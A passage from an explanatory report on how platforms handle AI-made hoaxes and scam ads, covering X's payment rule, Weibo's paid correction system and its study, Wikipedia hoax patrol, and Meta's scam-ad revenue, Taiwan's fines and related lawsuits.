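X might act sooner on other signals, such as a detection program's result, but it would then punish some people for posting real footage. Mantzarlis told AFP that X was unlikely to achieve both "high precision and high recall", that is, to catch most fakes without also penalising genuine videos. Grok's record in this war supports him. It labelled videos of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as deepfakes, which fed rumours about where he was. For hours, it also misidentified a genuine picture of the bombed girls' school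 in Minab, Iran, as an old one from elsewhere.

Professional fact-checkers may offer a safer way to speed up corrections, since notes that cite them tend to appear sooner. Of the 49 notes that Silverman and Mantzarlis examined, 21 cited a fact-checking website, but these sites get no money or other help under X's rule.

### Propagandists with no payments to lose

A government that posts a fake wants to influence opinion about the war, and X's payments make no difference to it. *The Tehran Times*, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted a satellite picture that seemed to show heavy damage to a US naval base in Bahrain. BBC Verify found a watermark from Google's AI tools in the picture and traced it to a real image from February 2025, which shows three vehicles parked in exactly the same places. Iran's embassy in Austria published an AI picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag. X's rule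 covers only videos, so it would not have applied to either picture even if X had been paying the accounts. Netanyahu's official account posted real footage of him with an AI-generated voice addressing Iranians in Farsi, a language he doesn't speak.

X's current terms bar it from paying accounts that belong to political or government organisations. In February, before the war, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, reported that more than two dozen accounts of Iranian officials and state media appeared to be paying X for subscriptions, possibly in breach of US sanctions. X later removed the blue ticks from some of them.

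Some people with no apparent financial motive also defended fakes after learning what they were. Suspending payments wouldn't have changed the mind of Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur for the Palestinians, who shared an AI picture of the bodies of Iranian girls. She said, "The picture is not the issue: the facts are," a defence similar to Amy Kremer's of the picture of the girl with the puppy.

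A platform can still limit a propagandist's audience. ISD's analysts first found both networks in X's recommended feed, so X could have reduced their reach by not recommending them. Removing posts is harder when the same material is on many platforms. RRM Canada, a government unit that monitors foreign influence operations, estimated that at least 83 million people saw Lego-style AI cartoons from Explosive Media, an outlet linked to the Iranian state. Platforms often removed the cartoons, but the outlet had opened accounts on TikTok, Rumble, Threads, Bluesky and several other services after its first success. Most of these cartoons were propaganda rather than hoaxes, because nobody would mistake Lego figures for real soldiers.

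### What TikTok, Meta and YouTube did

TikTok and Meta did not answer when BBC Verify asked whether they would introduce a rule like X's. TikTok banned 52 accounts over AI videos of women posing as Iranian soldiers, which had drawn more than 10 million views, according to ThePrint's *Iranian women in military uniform flooding social media are AI* (2026). The bans ended the accounts' reach and any income on TikTok, but came after most of the views. In April PolitiFact found AI videos of weeping American soldiers on both TikTok and YouTube.

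YouTube seems to have published no count of the war videos it labelled or removed. In June 2025, it marked a copy of a fake video of Iran shooting down an American B-2 bomber as "altered or synthetic", DW reported. Viewers had to learn elsewhere that all the bombers had returned safely.

Tuquero (2026) reported that Meta removed a network of 294 Instagram accounts linked to Iran. Meta acted much more slowly on an ordinary Facebook page. The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* describes a video from the June 2025 war that seemed to show widespread destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa. A self-described news page run from the Philippines posted it two days into the fighting, and it drew more than 700,000 views. AFP had already debunked a very similar TikTok video, but Meta applies fact-checkers' ratings only to identical or nearly identical posts,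 which may be why this one got no label. Six users reported the video, but Meta reviewed none of their reports. The page was eligible to earn money through Stars, a Meta program in which viewers pay creators.

Meta investigated the accounts behind the page only after the Board asked about them. It then disabled three, which took down the page and the video. The Board decided Meta should have given the post its "High Risk AI" label, which is for AI material that could seriously mislead people on important matters. Some members also wanted Meta to show such posts to fewer people or stop recommending them. The Board advised Meta to publish clear penalties for users who don't disclose AI, as X did the same month for paid accounts that post war videos.

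## Weibo's payments to users who correct false posts

Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, has paid users who correct false posts since 7 May 2025. X takes money away from people who post falsehoods but doesn't pay the volunteers who correct them. In the first three months of Weibo's payments, users wrote more than twice as many corrections as researchers would have expected without them. The number of corrections visible to readers also rose, but it's not clear that it rose more than it would have without the payments. Nobody outside Weibo knows whether the corrections came sooner.

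### How Weibo Annotations works and what it pays

Weibo had 591 million monthly users in March 2025 and reported $339.1 million in advertising and marketing revenue for that quarter. It had paid users to police posts before. In September 2017, China's internet regulator fined Weibo, Tencent and Baidu over illegal content that included political articles as well as fake news. That month, Weibo offered 200 yuan (then about $30) a month to users who flagged over 200 posts, which came to less than one yuan per post. Fortune (2017) reported that the ten users who flagged the most would also win prizes such as iPhones.

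Weibo began testing its correction feature, Weibo Annotations, in August 2023, while the authorities were calling for a cleanup of online rumours. It first opened it to verified corporate accounts and some influencers, according to China Film Insider's *Weibo Rolls Out Community Notes to Combat Misinformation*. By May 2025 more than 12 million accounts had access, and Weibo was receiving about 200 annotations a day.

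A user who doubts a post looks for evidence, writes an annotation and submits it. Weibo then decides whether to show it with the post, and the poster can appeal. Since Weibo doesn't wait for raters to agree, it could publish corrections much faster than X. One contributor said some of his annotations passed within "four or five minutes", though others took much longer. But a single company, which answers to a government that censors political posts, decides what counts as false.

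*When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes a full translation of Weibo's payment rules. An approved annotation earns 5 to 50 yuan (about $0.70 to $7), depending on how misleading the post is, how far it has spread, how quickly the annotation came and how helpful it is to others. If the post is part of Weibo's revenue sharing and has harmed the platform, the corrector receives all of the post's income. Weibo pays only for the first approved annotation on a post, and for at most three annotations per account per day.

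Someone who posts hoaxes for money loses no more on Weibo than on X, where a corrected post also forfeits its earnings. But Weibo's transfer of the earnings to the corrector may deter hoaxers better, because the more a hoax earns, the more others can gain by exposing it, which makes detection more likely. Paying only the first corrector should also get corrections written sooner, because people compete to be first.

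The transfer could also reward waiting, since the rules don't specify whether the corrector gets what the post earns after the correction. Suppose the corrector doesn't, and a post with a half-life of six hours will earn 100 yuan in all. It will have earned about 11 yuan after one hour and 50 after six. Leaving the flat payment aside, a user who could correct it after one hour would earn more on average by waiting until six hours have passed, unless the chance that somebody else corrects it first exceeds 78%. With only a few hundred annotations a day on the whole platform, that chance is probably lower for most posts.

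### What changed after the payments began

Lin and colleagues collected 102,994 public posts from August 2023 to July 2026 that carried the Weibo Annotations hashtag or similar markers, along with 431,407 comments. An AI model, which they tuned and tested against human judgements, identified 42,853 of the posts as real annotations, written by 9,917 accounts. It also scored each annotation from 1 to 5 on relevance, evidence, objectivity, helpfulness and fluency, and they used the average as their measure of quality.

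The number of annotations was already rising before May 2025, so a plain comparison of before and after would give the payments too much credit. The researchers therefore fitted a model to the 90 days before the payments and projected it over the next 90. For each measure, the model's value on day t is

z_t = β₀ + β₁t + (weekday effect) + ε_t, where ε_t = ρε_(t−1) + η_t

β₁ is the existing trend, and ε_t is whatever the trend and the weekday don't explain. A fraction ρ of the previous day's ε carries over, and η_t is random noise. For counts, z_t is roughly the square root of the count. The estimated effect of the payments is the gap between the projection and what happened.

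| Daily measure | Before | After | Projected without payments | Gap (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotations written | 17.0 | 76.6 | 32.0 | +139.5% (+84.5% to +220.4%) |
| Active contributors | 12.4 | 37.7 | 22.1 | +70.9% (+34.9% to +118.2%) |
| New contributors | 6.2 | 16.7 | 10.0 | +67.6% (+21.0% to +142.7%) |
| Quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.27 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 0.00 (−0.24 to +0.24) |
| Annotations displayed | 2.3 | 5.5 | 6.6 | −16.5% (−38.0% to +18.6%) |
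| Engagement per annotation (log scale) | 1.73 | 1.28 | 2.73 | −1.46 (−1.90 to −1.00) |

The payments almost certainly brought in more correctors. Lin and colleagues repeated the calculation for 19 earlier dates on which nothing had happened and found no jump as large in annotations or active contributors. The number of contributors then fell somewhat during the 90 days.

The result for displayed annotations is less certain. Their number more than doubled, from 2.3 to 5.5 a day, and the estimated effect is negative only because the model projected that the number would nearly triple without payments. A second method, which allowed the level and the trend to change on 7 May, found an immediate rise that then faded. At the estimated rates, the gain would have disappeared in about five weeks. Either way, the share of annotations that were displayed fell from about 14% to 7%.

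The researchers didn't check whether an annotation was on display until they collected the data, and by then 35% of all annotations were on posts that nobody could open. If an annotation led the poster or Weibo to delete a hoax, the study would count that annotation as not displayed, even though it had worked.

Readers also engaged less with each annotation. Total likes, comments and reposts for a typical annotation, converted from a logarithmic scale, fell from about 4.6 to about 2.6. The decline remained after the researchers accounted for newer annotations having had less time to collect reactions.

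Weibo reported about 200 annotations a day before the payments, but the researchers' sample included only 17, probably because many annotations didn't carry the hashtag. If paid contributors were more likely to use the hashtag, the true increase was smaller than 139.5%.

Lin and colleagues did not measure the time to correction. They had no access to Weibo's approval records, its payments, or the number of people who saw each annotation. Even if competing for payment made users write corrections sooner, the extra submissions may have lengthened the wait for review.

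### Why review probably became the limit

Users wrote more annotations and their quality stayed the same, yet the number displayed didn't clearly grow beyond its existing trend. The bottleneck therefore seems to come after users submit their annotations, most likely in Weibo's review. This is an inference, because the researchers couldn't see how many annotations Weibo reviewed each day. Some of the extra annotations may also have been duplicates, since several people can race to correct the same popular post.

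The cost of the payments probably isn't what holds Weibo back. If it approved 200 annotations a day and paid the maximum for each, it would spend about $125,000 a quarter, less than 0.04% of its advertising revenue. Weibo would otherwise have paid the transferred income to the poster, so that part costs it nothing extra. Reviewers cost more, because they have to check the evidence in rejected annotations as well as approved ones.

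Lin and colleagues interviewed 15 contributors in November and December 2025. One compared submitting an annotation to "buying a lottery ticket", and another had no way to look up his past submissions. Contributors guessed that rejections might have to do with the evidence, wording, timing, duplication or sensitivity of the topic, but they often got no clear explanation. One contributor with a dedicated support agent did get an explanation, which changed the posts he chose to correct. In public discussion of the system, the share of posts mainly about fairness and transparency rose from 7% before the payments to 19% afterwards. Some users suspected Weibo of treating certain accounts or topics differently, which the researchers could neither confirm nor rule out.

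The payment rules also favour easy corrections. Weibo bases payment on the harm the post does and the usefulness of the annotation, not on the work involved. One contributor estimated that an annotation took at least three to five times as long to write as an ordinary post, and longer when official sources contradicted each other. A user who spends a day checking a convincing fake may earn nothing if another user's annotation passes first. Nearly 79% of contributors appear only once in the data, and the most active 10% wrote 76% of the annotations.

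### Harassment of correctors

The corrections that reach the most people also attract the most abuse. On the average annotation with three reactions or fewer, 9% of comments were toxic, meaning insults, threats or similar abuse, compared with 63% on the average annotation with 256 or more. The AI model that classified the comments agreed with human judges about 80% of the time, so these figures are rough, but the gap is large.

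One contributor told the researchers, "I was cursed at in thousands of comments." Some people first asked him politely to remove the annotation, then attacked and blocked him when he didn't reply. Another contributor saw several accounts post nearly identical comments calling on Weibo to punish an annotated user or members of a rival camp. One group can also harass another by repeatedly annotating its posts.

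The payments did not detectably raise the share of toxic comments. But 50 yuan is little compensation for thousands of insults, and a contributor who wants the money without the abuse will avoid the most popular hoaxes. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger protection for contributors as an annotation's audience grows, such as abuse filters and a way to hide their identity.

### Experiments that reward people for sharing the truth

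Weibo pays people to correct false posts after others have shared them. Two groups of researchers have tested rewards that would lead people to share fewer of them in the first place.

Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, argue that platforms train users to share whatever gets attention, until they share out of habit. To test whether other rewards would build other habits, the researchers had 601 people decide whether to share each of 80 headlines. One group won points for sharing true headlines and not sharing false ones, a second won points for the opposite, and a third got no rewards. Everyone then decided whether to share 16 new headlines, half of them true, without any rewards.

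| Reward during the first 80 headlines | True headlines shared afterwards | False headlines shared afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 66% | 24% |
| None | 40% | 24% |
| For falsehood | 54% | 33% |

People who had won points for accuracy went on sharing more accurately than the others, but only because they shared more true headlines. They shared just as many false ones as people who had won nothing. False headlines fell from about 38% to 27% of everything they shared. A platform might welcome the rise in total sharing, but a hoax would have spread just as widely. The test came straight after the training, so it didn't measure whether the habit would last for weeks.

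Transparent Replications, in *Report #12* (2025), found serious problems elsewhere in the paper, especially in an experiment on whether thinking about accuracy deters habitual sharers. That experiment compared habitual sharers with "weak" sharers whose score was below the lowest possible on the habit scale. The reward experiment had fewer problems, mostly minor ones. Ceylan and her co-authors rejected most of the criticisms and said they had replicated their findings many times.

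*Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* (Globig, Holtz and colleagues, 2023) reports six experiments that used other people's reactions as the reward, with 951 participants on a simulated platform. In the first, 106 Americans saw 100 posts, half of them false, and could react with "like", "dislike", "trust" or "distrust". Discernment was the share of true posts that got a positive reaction minus the share of false posts that did, and the reverse for negative reactions. It averaged 0.127 for trust and distrust and 0.047 for like and dislike.

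In the second experiment, 288 people chose which of the same posts to share. Depending on their group, they saw how many others had trusted, distrusted, liked or disliked each post, or saw no counts. People who saw trust or distrust counts shared true posts at a rate 18 percentage points higher than false ones, compared with about 8 points in the other groups. In a third experiment, 391 people saw both trust and distrust counts, both like and dislike counts, or no counts, and the gaps were 10, 4 and 1 points respectively.

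Globig and colleagues describe this as less sharing of misinformation without less engagement, but their figures only partly support that description. The figures for the second experiment imply that people who saw trust or distrust counts shared about 23% of the false posts, compared with 30% for people who saw likes or dislikes. In the third, people who saw trust counts shared more of everything, including about 31% of the false posts, compared with 28% for people who saw likes and dislikes and 25% for people who saw no reactions.

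The participants also had no reason to press the buttons dishonestly. On a real platform, an influencer who asks followers to vote down a Community Note could just as easily ask them to "distrust" a rival's accurate post.

### How Wikipedia's unpaid editors catch hoaxes

Wikipedia pays neither its writers nor the people who check their articles. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) examines 21,218 hoax articles, about invented people, events or things, that editors of the English Wikipedia had found and deleted. Since November 2007, every new article has gone onto a list that trusted editors check, a process called patrol. They check 80% within an hour and 95% within a day.

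Of the hoaxes editors eventually caught, they flagged 90% within an hour of patrol, 92% within a day and 96% within a month. One in a hundred lasted more than a year. These figures slightly understate the delay, because they count from patrol rather than from when the article appears, and they leave out hoaxes nobody has found.

A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. The longer it survived, the more likely it was to keep surviving, presumably because nobody had a reason to check it again. An article about an invented war, the "Bicholim conflict", held Wikipedia's "good article" status for about five years.

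Wikipedia's editors are fast partly because someone looks at every new article, even if no reader has complained. A single patroller can flag a suspected hoax before other editors discuss deleting it, while a correction on Weibo has to wait for the company and one on X has to wait for the raters. Someone who writes a hoax article on Wikipedia also earns nothing from its views, so nobody writes hundreds of them for money.

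Delay also does less harm on Wikipedia. Among the 1,175 hoaxes that survived at least a week, the median hoax drew three views a day, so an hour's delay in correcting one would usually expose nobody. A post on X or Weibo can get most of its views within hours, and no group of volunteers could check every post. Ceylan and colleagues suggest checking only the news posts that draw heavy engagement from a small group of users, and holding them back until fact-checkers approve them. That would be a form of patrol for the posts most likely to do harm, though it would also delay some true news.

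Reviewers who judge articles by eye can miss hoaxes. In a 2016 study, Kumar and colleagues showed people pairs of Wikipedia articles, one real and one a hoax, and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web. People were right 66% of the time and tended to trust well-formatted articles. A program got 86% right on the same pairs by also using information from outside the article, such as how often other Wikipedia articles had mentioned the subject and what else the author had edited. AI can now make any hoax look professional, so this outside evidence is more useful to reviewers than it was then.

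## Deepfake investment ads on Facebook and Taiwan's fines

In a deepfake investment ad, an AI-made copy of a celebrity or politician recommends a scheme that will take the viewer's money. The scammer pays the platform to show the ad, so the platform's gain is much easier to measure than its gain from an unpaid hoax post. Meta's staff measured it, and the approximate results have been public since November 2025. Taiwan has also tested the effect of threatening Meta with fines larger than the company's profits there.

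### What Meta's staff thought the ads were worth

Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz reviewed internal documents that Meta's finance, legal, policy and safety staff had written over about four years. He and his colleague Engen Tham won a Pulitzer Prize for their reporting on Meta, and The Pulitzer Prizes republished the articles.

In late 2024 Meta's staff projected that ads for scams and banned goods, including fake investments, illegal casinos and banned medical products, would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. Staff also estimated that Meta earned about $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud. Users saw 15 billion such ads a day, so Meta earned roughly $1.28 for every thousand it showed.

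Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10.1% figure "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true number was lower because the estimate had counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give that number. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. Reports could have fallen because there were fewer scams or because fewer people bothered to report them. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages, which would discourage people from reporting more.

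Without the scam ads, Meta would lose less than the $7 billion that scammers paid. It sells each ad space by auction, so if it removed a scam ad, another advertiser would usually take the space at a somewhat lower price.

### How Meta treated advertisers it suspected

Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. This protects honest businesses, for which a mistaken ban can be very costly. But a company weighing the two mistakes would choose 95% only if it thought banning one honest advertiser was 19 times as bad as leaving one scammer in place (0.95 / 0.05 = 19). Scam victims might weigh the two mistakes differently.

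In 2024 Meta introduced "penalty bids" for advertisers it suspected of running scams but was less than 95% certain about. These advertisers had to offer more than others to win the same auction. This reduces the number of scam ads but increases the income from each. If the price rises by half and scammers buy a third fewer ads, Meta earns as much from them as before. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests scam reports fell and total ad revenue fell slightly.

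Meta also gave large advertisers more chances. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed active. Beijing Tengze Technology was among Meta's 200 biggest advertisers, although more than half its ads broke Meta's rules on deception. Meta raised the company's ad prices and later cut ties with it. Reuters visited the company's registered address and found a residential street in a mountain town.

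In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. That was roughly 4% of the $3.5 billion that the "higher risk" ads would bring in over six months. Revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake also counted towards the limit. The manager in charge told the team, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

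Meta staff expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam ads. In a November 2024 document, they estimated that ads with a higher legal risk, such as those falsely claiming to represent a public figure, brought in $3.5 billion every six months. They concluded that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. At that rate, Meta would earn back a $1 billion fine in about seven weeks. The same document records that Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulation was imminent, rather than voluntarily vet advertisers more strictly. Stone denied that this was the company's policy.

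Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. Meeting the 2027 target would still leave more than half of the 2024 share.

### Ads that stayed up while waiting for review

Meta's treatment of its Chinese ad agencies is the closest thing in the documents to a deliberate delay. China blocks Facebook, but Chinese companies can advertise on it to people abroad, and Meta sells most of those ads through 11 large agencies. Meta's systems often take down an ordinary advertiser's ad as soon as they flag it, but a flagged ad from one of these agencies stays up until a person reviews it, which can take days or never happen.

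Meta calls this "mistake prevention", and it does protect honest advertisers from the software's errors. But one employee wrote that the extra time was "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives by gaining massive impressions."

In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut the share of the company's Chinese revenue that came from banned ads from 19% to 9%. China brought in $18.4 billion that year, so ten percentage points would be worth about $1.8 billion annually. After an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg), in the words of one document, Meta told the team to pause and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%.

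Stone said the team was always temporary, that Zuckerberg had not ordered it shut down, and that he had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg did. In May 2025, when an employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies behind a new wave of banned ads, a colleague said no because "the revenue impact is too high."

### Advertiser verification and its price

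Advertiser verification requires advertisers to prove their identity before a platform runs their ads. Without it, a person can advertise on Facebook with little more than an account with a name and a birthdate, and can open another account after a ban. Verification ties the ads to a person or company that Meta can exclude and the police can look for. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them.

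Meta's staff calculated that they could introduce advertiser verification in any country in less than six weeks. They estimated that doing so everywhere would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified advertisers could cost up to 4.8% of total revenue. Based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that would be up to $7.9 billion more a year. Managers also worried about losing income from a badge with an identity check that Meta sells to businesses for up to $349.99 a month. Meta planned to announce a goal of verifying all advertisers in early 2025, postponed the announcement and then cancelled it.

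Meta's managers therefore had a measure they expected to reduce scams, knew how quickly they could introduce it and what it would cost, and decided against it. Stone replied that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other, more effective tools. He added that 70% of Meta's revenue already came from verified advertisers, up from the 55% staff had recorded for 2024.

Scammers can get around advertiser verification. Meta's consultants found that Chinese advertisers used AI to forge identity documents and could easily buy access to other people's accounts. Horwitz rented several such accounts for $30 or less each and ran ads promising a 10% weekly return, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Over 20,000 people saw them. Meta's AI tools even suggested new versions, one of which began, "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" But Meta's system would not let him show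 the ads in Taiwan or Singapore, both of which require verification.

### How Taiwan got Meta to comply

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Regulators also told Meta to respond to fraud reports within 24 hours. Meta asked for and got more time, but in the following months it did not fix the problem to the government's satisfaction.

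A much broader law, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, came into force on 31 July 2024. Global Compliance News (2024) reported that the Ministry of Digital Affairs then designated four foreign advertising platforms that had to follow it. Platforms had to verify all advertisers. They also had to remove a fraudulent ad within 24 hours of an official notice or risk a fine of up to NT$25 million (about $780,000), according to Taipei Times (2024).

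According to Meta's staff, regulators said they would fine the company $180,000 for every unverified scam ad it ran. The staff calculated that these fines would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, so leaving the country would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta estimated that rule-breaking ads brought in $342 million a year, or 18% of its ad sales in Taiwan, which implies total ad sales of about $1.9 billion. Fines for 1,900 unverified scam ads would have equaled the income from all the rule-breaking ads, and fines for about 10,600 would have equaled all of Meta's ad sales there. Meta hurried to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

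The fines that followed were much smaller because they were for lapses by a company that was mostly complying. Taipei Times (2025) reported the first fine, for two ads that did not disclose who paid for them.

| Date | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | NT$1 million | Two ads with undisclosed sponsors |
| June 2025 | NT$15 million | 23 ads with undisclosed sponsors |
| August 2025 | NT$2.5 million | Scam ads still up 24 hours after notice |
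| August 2026 | NT$5 million | Disclosure of AI or deepfake images of people in ads |
| August 2026 | NT$5 million | Handling of scam ads |

The fines for 2025 came to about $590,000, less than Meta earned from advertising in Taiwan in three hours. In September 2026, opposition lawmakers complained that the ministry was far too lenient. By their count, it had fined Meta an average of NT$31,000 (roughly $1,000) a case, according to 三立新聞網's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*. They wanted it to set clear standards and use the maximum fine of NT$100 million. The threat of a $180,000 fine per ad changed Meta's behaviour before anybody had to pay one, much as Smartmatic's letter did at Fox. If Meta came to expect fines of $1,000 instead, the threat would lose its force.

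### How quickly Meta removed the ads

The 24-hour rule produced rare figures on how long corrections take. Between 18 June and 14 July 2025, the Taipei City Government notified Meta of 1,763 infractions on Facebook, according to Taipei Times. Of these, 77, or about 4%, concerned false ads that Meta had failed to remove. After the fines of August 2026, Meta said it had dealt with more than 99% of the reported links within 24 hours, according to 三立新聞網's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*.

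The 24-hour limit starts only when the notice arrives. The Ministry of Digital Affairs said Taipei had been sending its notices on paper, every one or two days. An ad that inspectors found just after one notice went out could therefore run for three more days, two until the next notice and one until removal. A shorter limit seems feasible. LINE, a messaging service under the same law, told the ministry that its automated systems handled fraudulent accounts in less than an hour.

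Even a 24-hour limit, though, can prevent most of a paid ad's showings, which it could not do for an ordinary post's views.

### Whether scam ads fell by 96% or 29%

Taiwan's ministry told Reuters that its stricter rules had reduced investment scam ads by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94% over about a year. In Meta's own tests in the countries that required verification, scam ads fell immediately by up to 29%.

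The ministry counted the two kinds of scam its rules targeted most directly, while Meta's figure was for scam ads in general. Meta measured the immediate effect of verification, whereas the ministry's figures cover everything that happened during the year. Taiwan had also built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platforms, opened a website where citizens could report scams, and worked with private groups to detect them. If both figures applied to the same ads, verification would have cut every 100 scam ads to 71, and the other measures would have cut those 71 to four. Most of the fall would then have come from finding ads and getting them removed quickly, with verification making it harder for the same people to return.

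Neither figure comes from an independent source. The ministry was judging its own policy, and it hasn't said how many ads its count missed. Scammers who learned which words and faces the government's scanner looked for could avoid them, and the count would fall even if fraud didn't.

Meta proactively removed 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan from March 2024 to mid-July 2026, according to the ministry. It removed more than 3.1 million of these in 2026, according to 蘇 (2026), in *Meta最新數據公開！2026年主動下架 310萬詐騙廣告*. That is about 480,000 a month in 2026, compared with 355,000 a month before. Either scammers were submitting more ads or Meta was catching a larger share of them. People could have seen fewer scam ads in either case, so the removal figures don't settle whether they did.

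Fraud is still a serious problem in Taiwan. The opposition lawmakers cited official data showing losses of NT$164.3 billion (about $5 billion) over two years, and said that 90% of scam ads came from Meta's platforms. The losses include fraud by telephone and other channels, so they can't show what the advertising rules achieved.

### Where the blocked ads went

Some of the improvement in Taiwan came from scam ads moving to other countries. An advertiser on Facebook can choose several countries at once, and Meta's software divides the budget among them. Suppose a scammer spends $900 a day, split equally between Taiwan, Canada and Brazil. If Taiwan's rules block the ad there, the software can spend the full $900 in the other two countries. Canadians and Brazilians then see 50% more of the ad, and Meta still earns $900 a day.

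Meta's experiments found displacement, the movement of false content from a place that enforces its rules to one that does not. According to a March 2025 document, revenue from ads blocked in Taiwan "was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries," and "This would go for harm as well." The documents, as Reuters described them, give no figure for the share of blocked ads that moved, but they show that Meta recouped much of the lost revenue.

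When a national fine pushes hoax ads into other countries, the hoaxes continue there and the platform keeps much of the income the fine was meant to eliminate. But the shift also gives other governments a reason to act. Staff prepared a briefing for Zuckerberg warning that regulators in the newly affected countries would probably crack down too. They concluded that only verification "enforced globally" would reduce scams instead of relocating them. Stone could not say whether Zuckerberg had received the briefing.

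### Japan's cleaned-up searches

In 2024 Japanese regulators were also angry about scam ads, including AI-made celebrity endorsements, and Meta feared they would require it to verify advertisers. Meta removed more scam ads, but it focused on the ones regulators were likely to find.

Officials were searching the Ad Library, Meta's public database of its ads, to judge how well the company was dealing with fraudulent ads. Meta staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. After a few months they found fewer than 100 in a week and none in the last four days. Fumiaki Kobayashi, a member of the governing party, told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were "already decreasing". Japan did not require verification.

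Stone said there was nothing misleading about this, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms. Nobody could see the deleted ads, but if the officials' searches found one scam ad in 20 and Meta deleted all of those, the officials would see scams disappear while users saw only 5% fewer. Staff described the aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

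Meta then used the method in other markets, including the United States, India and Brazil, under what staff called a "general global playbook". Meta was to promise voluntary verification of advertisers a year before a law was due, ask for time to let it work, and after six months require it only of "new and risky" advertisers. If a law came anyway, Meta was to ask for an extension. Taiwan had already granted one extension under its 2023 law, and got full verification only after threatening Meta with a fine for every ad.

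The fines may not fully explain the difference between Taiwan and Japan. Japan is a larger market with its own politics, and its ministry declined to comment on why it held back. But in a written calculation for Taiwan, Meta's staff gave the size of the fines as the reason to comply.

### What a removed ad leaves uncorrected

Neither Meta's estimates nor Taiwan's figures separate ads with AI fakes from other scam ads, so the share that use AI is unknown, though it is clearly not negligible. Indicator, Silverman and Mantzarlis's publication, reported that eight advertising operations had spent more than $25 million on deceptive Meta ads, many with deepfakes of Donald Trump and other public figures. Meta says it labels ads made with its own AI tools and ads where it detects the use of another company's, but legitimate businesses use the same tools, so the label doesn't show that an ad is a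 scam.

Removing an ad doesn't alert people who have already seen it, including those who clicked on it and joined a WhatsApp group run by a supposed investment adviser. Meta's software may even show the people who clicked more scams, because it chooses ads based on what people have clicked on before.

Rob Leathern, who led Meta's work against scam ads until 2020, has proposed that when platforms remove an ad as a scam, they notify everyone who clicked on it. Many investment scams take days or weeks to persuade a victim to send money, so a warning sent days later might still arrive before the payment. Meta has records of who clicked, and it already sends similar notices about posts that get Community Notes.

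*Indicator* also argues that platforms should have to give up their earnings from scam ads, with the money used to help victims or fight fraud. Meta would then not profit from keeping a scam ad up longer.

### Lawsuits and the European case in 2026

Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from most suits over users' posts, so plaintiffs have focused on Meta's own conduct. In May 2026, Santa Clara County, California, sued over Meta's penalty bids, its public promises to fight scams and the AI tools that rewrite advertisers' text and pictures. County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* asks for civil penalties, restitution and a court order for Meta to stop the conduct. It relies heavily on the Reuters articles, so it adds little independent evidence.

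Three users sued Meta in September, alleging that it had helped create, place and target fraudulent cryptocurrency ads (Kitson, 2026, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*). Rhode Island also sued in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). Meta has argued in court that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping every user from misleading content (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*). That is a fair point, but the plaintiffs mostly object to Meta not taking measures that it could have taken.

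In August 2026 Poland called on the European Commission to impose a €250 million penalty on Meta for running fraudulent advertisements, as Xinhua reported in *Poland asks EU to fine Meta 250 mln euros over scam ads* (2026). At $7 billion a year, Meta would earn that back in about 15 days. On 3 December the Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on harmful online content, and called on it to overhaul how it handles scam ads (AsiaOne, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026). Meta can still respond before any fine.

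The act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion for Meta. Meta staff's highest estimate of the cost of worldwide verification in its first year, $2 billion plus 4.8% of revenue, also comes to about 6% of revenue. A fine would be paid once, while the lost revenue would recur every year. But a fine of that size would be the first penalty over scam ads to approach Meta's estimate of the cost of preventing them.

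## Laws that require AI labels or fast removal

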